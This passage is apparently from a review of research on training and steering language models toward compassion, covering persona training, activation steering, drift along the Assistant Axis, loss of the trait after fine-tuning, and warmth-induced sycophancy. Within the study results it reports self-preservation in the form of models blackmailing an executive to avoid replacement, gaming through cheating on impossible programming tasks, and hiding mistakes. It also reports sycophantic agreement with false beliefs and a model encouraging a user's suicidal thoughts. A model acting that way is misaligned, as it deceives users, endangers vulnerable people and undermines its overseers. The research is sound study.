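A second test is closer to a real conversation. The original model wrote the first reply in its usual assistant's tone, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply. A model that only continues the tone of the existing text would reply as the standard assistant. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every persona correctly and would be about 0.09 for random guesses among eleven. It also shows how often GLM 4.5 Air judged the fully trained model's replies more coherent than those from steering or prompting, in a separate comparison on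 the 500 prompts.

| Model | Follow-up F1, preference training only | Follow-up F1, with self-reflection data | Coherence wins over steering | Coherence wins over prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 78.4% | 89.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 94.4% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 82.1% | 56.5% |

The self-reflection data clearly helped the models return to character after a reply in another voice. But the test covered only one follow-up turn and didn't include steering or prompting.

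The coherence results are weaker evidence, partly because GLM 4.5 Air judged models trained on its own replies. The steering may also have been too strong. In one example, the steered sarcastic model answered a question about vaccines with a long run of hyphenated words in capitals, which weaker steering might have prevented. The win over prompting on Gemma is close to an even split, given a standard error of 6.2 points.

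The robustness scores are averages over eleven personas, so none is for the loving persona alone. The eleven include a poet and an over-apologetic assistant, which a classifier could probably recognise from a few words. If the other ten personas scored a perfect 1.0, the loving persona could score 0.45 and the average would still be 0.95. The loving persona is also among the easier ones to confuse with others, since the "flourishing" persona is also kind and the "humorous" one is warm.

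The classifier may also reward style, so a reply full of gentle phrases could count as loving even if it misunderstood the person. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that their automated judges may introduce bias and circularity, and recommend checking the results with human raters. All three models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Lambert's textbook also favours character training over prompting and steering, but Lambert co-wrote this study, so the book is not independent support.

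### Steering against a dismissive prompt

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) ran a better-tuned test of steering on larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. They gave each model a system prompt that told it to be dismissive, then tried to restore its compassion by steering. In parallel tests, the prompt told the model to hide its own mistakes, and they used steering to try to restore its honesty.

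To find the compassion direction, they had each model answer 50 emotionally difficult messages under compassionate and dismissive system prompts. They then fitted a logistic regression classifier, which draws a boundary between the two groups of activations. Its direction was almost identical to the difference of means, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 for Llama and 0.98 for Qwen, but the classifier's boundary also lets the code leave tokens unchanged if they are already on the compassionate side.

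Let *p* be a token's position along the compassion direction and *m* the position of the boundary. The team compared three methods:

- The fixed method adds the same amount to every token.
- The target method moves every token below *m* to a chosen position *s*.
- The mirror method moves every token below *m* to *p* + 2α(*m* − *p*). With α at 1, the token ends up as far above the boundary as it was below it.

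Suppose the boundary is at 2, the target is at 5, the fixed method adds 4 and α is 1.

| Starting position | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.9 | 5.9 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The mirror method barely moves the token at 1.9 because it was already close to the target for compassion, and neither selective method moves the token at 3. But these methods can also make large changes. In the Llama compassion tests, the target was 24 standard deviations above the average for compassionate replies, and the mirror method used an α of 3.

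GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored replies to 40 new messages from 0 to 100 for compassion and, separately, for coherence.

| Condition | Llama compassion | Llama coherence | Qwen compassion | Qwen coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compassionate prompt, no steering | 81 | 94 | 83 | 95 |
| Dismissive prompt, no steering | 25 | 88 | 20 | 91 |
| Dismissive prompt, fixed | 78 | 87 | 71 | 95 |
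| Dismissive prompt, target | 75 | 91 | 77 | 95 |
| Dismissive prompt, mirror | 71 | 95 | 78 | 95 |

Steering restored most of the lost compassion in both models, a much larger effect than the empathy studies found in small models. Those studies tested ways to make an ordinary model more empathic, whereas this one tested ways to repair a model that its prompt had made cold. No method did better than asking the model for compassion. These results support using steering to protect a model's compassion, but they don't show that steering can make a model that already behaves well more caring.

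The team got these scores by steering every token, including those in the dismissive prompt. When they steered only the reply, compassion reached 62 in Llama and 58 to 60 in Qwen. They suggest that steering the prompt's tokens weakens the hostile instruction before the reply begins, which would explain part of the success of steering every token.

The test is also unusually favourable to the vector, because the researchers built the vector from the contrast between compassionate and dismissive prompts and then used it against a dismissive prompt. The test therefore used new user messages but a familiar kind of pressure. The researchers did test their honesty vector under new kinds of pressure. In the game Among Us, where impostors win by lying to their crewmates, steering Llama's two impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' share of wins from 49% to 95% with the target method and to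 80% with the mirror method. Nobody has reported a similar test for the compassion vector, such as a negotiation in which the model does better by ignoring the other side's distress.

### Ten turns of comfort

Herbster and colleagues also ran 40 ten-turn conversations in which an unsteered copy of the model played an overwhelmed person seeking support. The steered copy kept its dismissive prompt throughout. All three methods restored compassion over the conversation, on both Llama and Qwen.

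Llama's writing held up less well under the fixed method, losing coherence over the ten turns. The share of repeated four-word sequences within single replies rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn, and the model reused more sentences from earlier replies. The mirror method caused the least repetition, and the target method fell between the two. Unsteered models also repeat themselves more as a conversation grows, since there is more to repeat, but steering increased the repetition further. In 20 five-turn conversations about concealed mistakes, the methods restored honesty and ranked in the same order for repetition.

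The fixed method probably causes a loop. It pushes every token towards the same consoling phrases, and once those phrases are in the conversation, the model is more likely to repeat them. The mirror method pushes less as the activations approach the boundary and stops once they cross it, so it is less likely to start the loop.

Repetition is a more serious fault in care than in honesty. A true statement is still true when repeated, but a person who describes three different fears and gets the same "I'm here for you" each time would reasonably conclude that nobody is listening. The compassion judge's prompt contained a user's message and the model's answer, so the judge could give the same consolation full marks every time. The compassion score may therefore stay steady over ten turns while the conversation gets worse.

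Selective steering also did less damage to general ability than fixed steering. Unsteered Llama scored 82.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. With compassion steering, it scored 82.1% under the mirror method, 78.3% under the target method and about 75% under the fixed method. But the selective methods depend on where the boundary falls. In Llama, much ordinary text falls on the dishonest side of the honesty boundary, so the target method also steered the model during exam questions and lowered its score by 16 points. A badly placed compassion boundary could make the model console people who ask routine technical questions.

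### Emotional conversations and the Assistant Axis

A model can also lose its character without being told to. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how far three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters moved from their default character during different kinds of conversation. The measurement used a direction in each model's activations, found by taking the average when the model answered as itself and subtracting the average when it fully played other characters. Engineers and consultants are near the assistant end of this direction, and bards and ghosts are near the other end.

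Other language models then played users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns each. The tested models stayed close to their default character while helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations, where people most need care, and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three tested models and all three simulated users.

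Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mainly on what the user has just written, although that message depends on the earlier conversation. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A user who described their hands shaking at a pottery class was more likely to move the model than one who asked for a checklist. Because length alone does not explain the drift, a fifteen-turn conversation about spreadsheets would be a poor test of whether a caring character lasts.

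A model could drift a long way from its default character along the Assistant Axis and stay just as warm, or become warmer, because in Qwen 3 32B a separate component runs from caregivers and counsellors at one end to hackers and spies at the other. The researchers didn't track warmth during these conversations, so their results can't show whether care itself fades.

The drift can still be dangerous. In one conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama-3.3-70B drifted from its default character and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. In other cases, drifting models reinforced delusions or supported a user's withdrawal from other people. A model could do any of these things in an affectionate tone, which is a good reason to test a caring persona for judgement as well as warmth.

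Lu and colleagues reduced the harm with activation capping, which prevents activations from falling too far along the axis:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest position allowed along it. If τ were 2, tokens at −1 and 1.9 would both move to 2, and a token at 3 would stay at 3. The team set τ close to the model's usual position and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to prompts that assign the model a dangerous role fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks, including one of emotional intelligence. Capping also reduced the harm in the conversation with the suicidal user, but this is only one case.

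The same formula would work with a compassion direction, setting a minimum level of compassion instead of always adding a constant amount. Herbster and colleagues' target method is similar, but it moves tokens well past the boundary.

Capping the Assistant Axis could conflict with a trained persona. If a loving model normally sits below the cap, capping would pull it away from its intended behaviour and towards the standard assistant. The conflict may be small, because steering base models towards the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Maiya and colleagues have released their loving models, so researchers could test this by running Lu and colleagues' therapy conversations on them, which would also show whether a trained loving character lasts for fifteen turns.

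## Whether the trait survives further training

A caring trait trained into a small model can weaken sharply after further training on a few thousand unrelated examples. The closest evidence comes from one group's experiments on compassion for animals in Llama 3.1 8B, none of which involved training on activations. How much of the trait survived depended on what the later training taught and which model the researchers used for comparison.

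Developers usually train a model more than once. A company might take an open model, teach it to answer questions, fine-tune it on support tickets, and repeat the last step every few months with new tickets. The loss in each round measures only how well the model fits the new data, so training can change the weights behind a caring trait if that improves the fit. Even if the trait survives, the activations may shift enough that an old steering vector no longer works.

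### Moving a vector to a newer version

Suppose fine-tuning turns a model's caring direction from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), so that the cosine between the two is 0.8. Adding the old vector to the fine-tuned model moves its activations by 0.8 along the new caring direction and by 0.6 at right angles to it, with unknown effects. At a cosine of 0.4, the sideways movement would be 0.92, more than twice the movement along the caring direction, and raising the steering strength would increase both.

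Versions of one model start from the same weights, so their directions should match better than those of unrelated models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tested this with vectors trained to improve performance in maths. It moved them between base models and the versions tuned for instructions or maths, and measured the share of the benefit that carried over:

$$g = \frac{S_{\text{borrowed}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

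Here *S* is the model's score with a borrowed vector, with its own vector or with no vector. A model that scores 40% with no vector, 60% with its own and 48% with a borrowed one has a *g* of 0.4. Base models that borrowed vectors from their tuned relatives had *g* values from 0.28 to 0.74, so a borrowed vector helps, but clearly less than the model's own.

Other work on transfer covers traits besides care. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with reasoning. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) deals with sentiment, and first maps one version's internal coordinates onto the other's. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues that moved vectors for power-seeking between related models.

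Poor transfer is a minor problem for vectors made by subtracting averages. Recomputing one takes a single pass over a few hundred examples, so a developer should keep the examples and discard the old vector.

A trait held in the weights is harder to replace. The ideal test would be to train a caring trait through activations, fine-tune the model on unrelated data, and measure how much of the trait remained. I found no such test, and nobody seems to have published even the first step.

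### Documents about animals

The closest evidence comes from a study that trained the trait through text. *Document-tuning for robust alignment to animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) compared two ways of teaching Llama 3.1 8B compassion for animals. It is the latest version of the study, which also circulates as *Alignment midtraining for animals*.

One copy of the model trained on the generated documents described earlier, which include policy memos and research abstracts. Many cite a supposed Berkeley finding that helpful, harmless AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. The other copy trained on questions paired with compassionate answers. One question asks whether yaks on organic farms are more likely to be treated cruelly, and the answer begins by agreeing that they can be.

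Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested both copies on the Animal Harm Benchmark, since renamed ANIMA, which they helped develop. It has 26 questions, many of which don't mention welfare. One user wants strategies for moving a colony of foxes out of a city park, and another needs help scheduling an insecticide spray across 1,200 acres of corn. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, grades each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria apply, such as offering a less harmful alternative that costs little. A model that refuses to discuss the subject scores badly.

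They then fine-tuned both copies on ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with animals.

| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 |

The gap after 2,500 examples was statistically significant, and the one after 5,000 was not.

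The first row overstates the advantage of documents as a format. The document-trained copy learned from about 27 times as many tokens about compassion (5.12 million versus 0.19 million), because the other copy's answers were short and its training ignored the questions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this and describe the result as a comparison of two whole training procedures.

### What disappeared after 5,000 examples

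The document-trained model's compassion score fell 29 points over the first 2,500 examples and then rose 4 over the next 2,500, so the table doesn't show a steady decline. The gap between the two models finally closed because the other model gained 10 points.

Training on ordinary examples can raise a model's ANIMA score by making it better at answering questions. Without any training about animals, the base version of Llama scored 10.2%, and it scored 17 to 20% after training on 5,000 ordinary examples, depending on the data set. ANIMA therefore measures some mixture of compassion and skill at answering.

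A comparison with a model that had no compassion training is more useful. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained this control in the same way, but on documents about urban density instead of animals. They then trained each model on 5,000 unrelated examples. Afterward, the animal-trained model scored 55.7% and the control 44.8%. The later training erased the difference between two ways of teaching compassion, but teaching it still raised the score by about 11 points.

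Public accounts of the study stress different results. The abstract gives 77% against 40% and reports that the advantage disappeared. The web summary of *Alignment midtraining for animals* leads with the 11-point advantage over the urban-density control. In a post for animal advocates, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) claim that the effect survives "partly", which seems about right. The reported number of documents also varies, from 2,500 to 3,000, even within the paper.

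The 11-point figure is less certain than its p-value of about 0.001 suggests. The researchers asked each question 30 times, which measures how much one model's answers vary but not how much the results would change if the model were trained again. The document-trained models in the two experiments had nearly the same training and scored 52.2% and 55.7%, so a difference of a few points could easily be noise.

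The results also conflict with earlier work by Tice and colleagues, who found that documents describing AI systems as well aligned had effects that lasted through later supervised training. In a separate experiment with 5,400 documents, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that supervised training greatly reduced compassion. They suggest that the order of training explains the difference, because Tice and colleagues started from base models, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from a model that already followed instructions. But they say the 5,400-document experiment also started from the base version of Llama, so the order can't be the whole explanation.

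### Compassion for people

The animal documents also seem to have made the model more compassionate towards humans. Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested this with a separate set of questions. In one, an office worker is tired of a homeless person asking for money and wants to make them stop. The animal-trained model did significantly better than the urban-density control, both before further instruction training (p = 0.007) and after it (p = 0.009).

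They take this as evidence that the documents strengthened a general representation of compassion. That would matter because a single representation could then cover people and animals, but they didn't look at the model's activations. Their human-compassion category has only five questions, and the paper gives p-values without the scores behind them. The question-by-question results also come from models with 100 steps of further training, compared with 500 in the animal test.

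With so little instruction training, both models often drifted into gibberish or another language, and many of the answers were barely usable. This happened about equally often in each model, which makes it less likely that the animal-trained model did better because it was more coherent. A more direct check would be to test a probe for compassion on stories about people and about animals, before and after training.

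### Helpfulness data and coding data

The content of the later training can matter more than the amount. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on 3,000 compassion documents. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of general requests and answers, and another on 5,000 coding examples from Magicoder.

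They repeated the comparison with reinforcement learning, using 1,500 prompts for each copy. They used GRPO, which, like VSPO, reinforces replies that score above their group's average. A reward model scored the replies. The table shows the scores on the 30 English questions in a newer version of ANIMA. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

| Later training | ANIMA score |
|---|---|
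| None | 60.2% |
| Supervised, helpfulness | 35.7% |
| Supervised, coding | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, helpfulness | 15.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, coding | 30.3% |

Earlier versions of the paper gave 18.7% and 32.0% for reinforcement learning, which the researchers had averaged differently over slightly different questions.

One question comes from a farmer who is thinking of culling several hundred wild horses. The helpfulness-trained model recommended culling and fencing, gave a per-head budget for aerial shooting, and scored zero. The coding-trained model also listed culling as perhaps the most effective option, but it raised the ethical problem, described fertility control and adoption, and got full marks.

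Seawell and colleagues attribute the difference to overlapping representations. Helpfulness data is full of opinions and judgments, so learning it may alter the same internal representations that compassion relies on, while code would mostly use other ones. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure any representations.

Training on Dolly may simply have damaged the model. ANIMA includes control questions that check whether a model extends moral concern to things that plainly can't feel. The model scored 56% on these before further training, 22% after Dolly and 78% after Magicoder. Two of 20 sampled replies from the Dolly model were garbled. Asked about a distressed colleague, it wrote that certain habits can "lateralize energy from emotional distress".

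The study also has no version of Llama that got the same later training without first being trained on the compassion documents. If such a model also did much better after coding data than after Dolly, the difference would have little to do with preserving compassion. Magicoder might simply teach the model to write longer, better organised answers, which are more likely to mention alternatives and trade-offs.

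The case for coding data is even weaker with reinforcement learning. The coding-trained model kept twice as much of its score as the helpfulness-trained one, but it still lost half of it. The two also had different reward models, so the training data wasn't the only difference. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's 5,400-document experiment, reinforcement learning with a similar helpfulness reward did not reduce compassion. Neither paper explains why the results differ.

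The supervised result on ANIMA is the best supported. In a second run, the coding-trained model again scored higher than the helpfulness-trained one, both in English and in other languages. Training on Dolly lowered the score by 24 points on the English questions and 16 points on those in other languages, compared with no later training.

A result on wider moral reasoning did not hold up as well. On 67 English questions from MORU, a benchmark of morally uncertain situations, the coding-trained model scored 71.9% and the helpfulness-trained one 46.4%. In another run that added Malay and Hindi, the overall difference vanished, which Seawell and colleagues attribute mostly to poor answers in Hindi. But poor Hindi answers can't explain why the English gap also shrank in that run, from 25.5 points to 2.8.

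### When text in favour of animals lowers the score

Training on a small amount of pro-animal text can make a model less favourable to animals. Researchers from the same organisation fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on sets of 100 passages about animals, each about 140 characters long. The passages came in pairs that differed in one feature of style. For example, one version described freeing an animal from a ventilation shaft as a moral duty, and the other as a protocol.

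The researchers then gave each model 50 questions, each with two prepared answers, and measured which answer the model assigned a higher probability. For octopus farming, one answer was that the practice is unethical, and the other was that consumer demand justifies it even though octopuses suffer.

Before fine-tuning, the Llama model leaned strongly towards the pro-animal answers. Fine-tuning on most of the passage sets weakened that preference, and only three of the ten features strengthened it. Hedged language and concrete sensory detail had the worst effects in both models. Passages with moral vocabulary, vivid harm or a clear story did better than their plainer counterparts.

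The researchers suspect that training on a hundred short passages replaced a broad disposition, learned from a huge body of text, with a narrow one. If so, a hundred passages on an unrelated topic, such as gardening, might have had the same effect.

The hedging result may partly reflect sentence structure. The researchers acknowledge that the answers against animals more often had the form "yes, but". Training on hedged sentences could make that form more likely without changing the model's view of animals.

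All three studies come from Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a small organisation that wants AI systems to care about animals and raises money for that work. Its researchers generated the training data and helped write the benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the main set of documents and marked the answers. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared models that generate documents, Gemini's documents led to a score of 46.7%, against 37.3% for Grok's and 38.4% for Claude's. They suggest that Gemini writes better data for this purpose, but Gemini may also prefer answers that resemble its own writing, and nobody has checked its marks against human ratings. The group has published results that weaken its case, including the loss after 5,000 examples, and has corrected its own figures, but independent replication would still be very valuable.

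### What might preserve the trait

The easiest precaution is to measure the trait after every round of training, since a company that tests only helpfulness and safety wouldn't notice if compassion disappeared. Seawell and colleagues consider this the one recommendation that their results directly support. They also cite Runjin Chen and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning moves a model along its persona vectors in predictable ways. A developer could therefore use a steering vector for compassion to track the model's position along that direction during training, and stop if it fell.

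**Adding caring examples to later training** is the most obvious remedy. Seawell and colleagues suggest putting animal-welfare scenarios into the helpfulness data, so that the model learns that a good answer about foxes takes their welfare into account. Replay is a similar method, in which a trainer keeps mixing in some of the original documents. Seawell and colleagues tested neither method. The short-passage experiment suggests that a few narrow examples might do harm, so the examples would need to cover as wide a range of situations as the trait itself.

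**Changing the order of training** could also help. A developer could train on the compassion documents last, so that no later training overwrites them. The 76.8% score came from a model at that stage. But this only postpones the problem until the next update. Seawell and colleagues propose training on coding data before helpfulness data as a buffer, which is also untested. Developers building an assistant can't realistically leave out helpfulness data.

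Developers could protect the trait during further training by freezing some layers or using elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier training. Both methods require knowing which weights hold the trait, and both make the model worse at learning new things. Preventative steering might also help, but it is untested against callousness.

A little evidence supports **tying the trait to the assistant's identity**. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents describing compassion as something AI assistants naturally develop had a larger effect than documents about animal welfare alone. The trait started out stronger, but supervised training still reduced it.

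**Reapplying a steering vector** would work best if later training suppresses compassion without destroying it. Seawell and colleagues think this is possible, citing work by Kotha and colleagues in which fine-tuning changed which task a model inferred from a prompt but left its earlier abilities intact. Herbster and colleagues' experiments are also somewhat encouraging, since steering restored most of the compassion that a dismissive prompt had removed. But that result may not carry over to fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights as a prompt does not.

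Researchers could test this fairly easily because the compassion-trained Llama model is public. They could compute a compassion vector from it, fine-tune it on Dolly and add the vector back. Fine-tuning on Dolly lowered the model's ANIMA score by 24.5 points. If the old vector recovered most of those points, and a random vector of the same length did not, the trait was probably still in the model but no longer affecting its answers.

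## Side effects on honesty, accuracy and safety

Making a model warmer tends to make it more likely to tell people what they want to hear. Anthropic found this by steering Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a team at Oxford found it by fine-tuning five other models. Researchers disagree about how much of the damage warmth itself causes, and nobody has shown that warmth has to come with flattery.

### The "loving" vector and sycophancy

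The "loving" vector becomes more active before Claude answers someone in trouble, but also before it answers much lighter messages. Anthropic wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion should differ from Claude's, and in all eight the vector's activity rose between the end of the message and the moment just before the reply. One user had lost a job after fifteen years and another had been ignoring chest pains, but a third was bored by a sales report and a fourth had just learned that honey never spoils. The vector seems to track friendly replies in general as much as responses to suffering.

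Anthropic also looked at its own sycophancy test, in which users make claims that are very unlikely to be true. One user believed that their late grandfather was communicating by flickering the lights. The "loving" vector was strongly active while Claude acknowledged the comfort this belief gave, and less active while it explained that brains are good at finding patterns.

The researchers then steered Claude on this test at strengths from −0.1 to 0.1, where 0.1 means the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation at that layer. Adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy. Anthropic plots these results as curves without giving percentages in the text, so the direction of the effects is clearer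 than their size.

In one example, a user says that their paintings predict the future and that they are now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude asked how many paintings had not come true, suggested a sealed and dated test, and recommended talking to someone about the fear. With "loving" at 0.1, it called the paintings a gift and advised the user to paint joy and healing. With "loving" at −0.1, it made much the same arguments as the unsteered model but without the sympathy. The unsteered reply was the best of the three, which suggests that steering a well-trained model along this vector in either direction can make its replies worse.

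Raising the strength of the "calm" vector from −0.1 to 0.1 cut Claude's cheating on impossible programming tasks from about 65% to about 10%, but it also made Claude more sycophantic. A developer who tested only for cheating would miss the sycophancy and think the vector was an improvement.

### What happened in open models

Two replications of large parts of Anthropic's study, both using open models, found similar emotion vectors, but these had much weaker effects on behaviour. Neither replication tested sycophancy.

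*Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) used Llama-3.1-8B with the same 171 emotions and the same number of stories. In 9 of 12 short scenarios, the intended emotion's vector was the most active. When Tylenol doses and similar quantities were varied, the vectors' activations changed in the expected direction in 19 of 24 cases. The vectors predicted the model's preferences among 64 activities about as well as they had in Claude. For example, the correlation for "hostile" was −0.71 in Llama and −0.74 in Claude.

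Steering shifted preferences as expected in Claude but mostly not in Llama. Anthropic scored Claude's preferences on an Elo scale, and steering toward "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, while steering toward "hostile" lowered it by 303. In Llama, steering toward "content" lowered the average score by 4.6 points and steering toward "hostile" raised it by 0.7. Only 3 of the 35 emotions Hong tried moved preferences in the expected direction.

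Hong thinks the direction reversed because positive emotions made Llama reject unsafe activities so strongly that the average fell. Hong attributes the small effects to Llama's weaker preferences, but this can explain only part of the difference, because Llama's scores covered a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, while the effects were about 50 times smaller. Hong also steered only one layer, while Anthropic steered several, which may account for some of the rest.

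*Gemotions*, a self-published replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, found that "compassionate", "kind", "loving", "empathetic" and "sympathetic" formed their own cluster. It also tested steering on Anthropic's blackmail scenario, in which a model can threaten an executive to avoid being replaced. Gemma blackmailed the executive in 86% of trials without steering, 82% with "calm" added and 91% with "calm" subtracted. With 100 trials in each condition, even the largest gap, between 82% and 91%, could be chance (p is about 0.06). In an early version of Claude, adding "calm" at the same nominal strength had cut the blackmail rate from 22% to zero, and adding "desperate" had raised it to 72%.

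*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked as expected in all nine models tested (124 million to 3 billion parameters). But the published figures measure how active the target emotion was after steering, and adding a vector raises activity along that vector almost by definition.

The evidence linking the "loving" vector to flattery comes from one company's study of one model. It is also somewhat unclear what the vector represents. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) points out that a method based on emotional stories can't distinguish an emotion from the situations that usually go with it. If the "loving" vector partly represents scenes in which people cherish each other, adding it would make the model talk more like the people in those scenes, who seldom correct each other's facts.

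### Fine-tuning five models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher provide evidence that doesn't depend on steering. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 ChatGPT replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o.

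The warmth measure was how much more likely a reply would be after words such as "The friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters agreed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer. Both measures cover how a reply comes across, not whether it helps anyone.

The models made more mistakes on all four tests of factual accuracy after they were fine-tuned to be warm. Before fine-tuning, their error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

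| Test | Subject | Average rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 |

Ibrahim and colleagues then added a sentence or two to each question expressing a feeling, a relationship with the model, how much was at stake, or a mistaken belief about the answer. The next table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

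| What the user added | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Any of three emotions | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat and asks whether it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees. Anger and happiness made no significant difference to the gap between the two models, so sadness seems to have a particular effect. This is a problem for emotional support, where many users are sad and some believe false things about their health or themselves.

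The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 percentage points, which is higher than most of these averages. That range probably describes the worst-affected models and conditions.

The researchers ran several checks on whether warmth was responsible:

- **General ability.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and school maths, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
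- **Length.** Warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters on average compared with 877. Allowing for this reduced the rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
- **Cold fine-tuning.** Three of the models trained on the same conversations with replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Changes in their error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13.
- **Prompting.** Asking the same three models to be warm, without any training, caused similar but smaller and less consistent losses.

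Cold fine-tuning is the most important check. The researchers strengthened it before publication by adding GPT-4o to the two models tested in the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The cold models in the preprint made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in about 90% of conditions, and adding GPT-4o lowered that share to 79%.

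Cold replies are not a neutral control, because training a model to be direct may teach it to correct people, which could offset damage from fine-tuning itself. A fairer control would use the original replies, with their tone unchanged.

### Warmth or fine-tuning?

Shi and colleagues ran that control in their October 2026 reply. They expanded the data to 15,870 conversations and trained three small models on the original responses, on warm versions, and on "adaptive" versions whose tone depended on the subject. Training on the original responses did about as much damage as training on the warm ones.

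| Model and test | Correct before training | After neutral training | After warm training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1, TruthfulQA | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1, TriviaQA | 49% | 35% | 44% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is the change in the kind of text the model is trained on, not warmth. Their results do show that some of the loss in small models is unrelated to tone, but they don't explain away the *Nature* results. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on models with at least 32 billion parameters and used about a tenth as many conversations, and that amount of training may damage larger models less. General damage also wouldn't explain why the gap grew when users were sad but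 not when they were angry or happy.

Some of Shi and colleagues' results also count against their conclusion. Prompting GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply cut its TriviaQA score from 73% to 62% without changing its weights. The effect depended on the model and the task. The same prompt raised Llama's score on school maths from 39% to 65% but halved its score on medical reasoning.

The sycophancy test can't show whether training made the three models more sycophantic, because they gave a non-sycophantic answer only 4 to 6% of the time before any training, which left little room for sycophancy to increase.

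Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. Warm training on this set changed TruthfulQA scores by no more than two points. But it lowered honesty in all three models on MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. Scores fell from 50% to 27% in Llama, from 31% to 22% in Qwen and from 68% to 55% in DeepSeek. This experiment had no neutral version for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the fall came from warmth. With the larger data set, the warm models had been more honest than the neutral ones.

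The adaptive version scored higher than the warm one on MASK in all three models and with both data sets, although one of the six gaps was only three points. In the smaller data set, the adaptive version was firm with users who were seeking agreement, professional about medicine and safety, and warm when someone needed emotional support. This suggests that developers can avoid some of the loss of honesty by limiting when a model is warm.

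### Ability and refusals under strong steering

Strong steering can also make a model less capable. Herbster and colleagues found that fixed compassion steering lowered Llama's MMLU score, but nobody seems to have measured how general ability falls as a care vector gets stronger.

Steering with Anthropic's "angry" vector can impair a model's planning while its text stays readable. In a test where Claude could blackmail an executive over his affair, it did so most often at a steering strength of about 0.025. At 0.1, it was more likely to angrily expose the affair to the whole company, which gave up the leverage it needed for blackmail.

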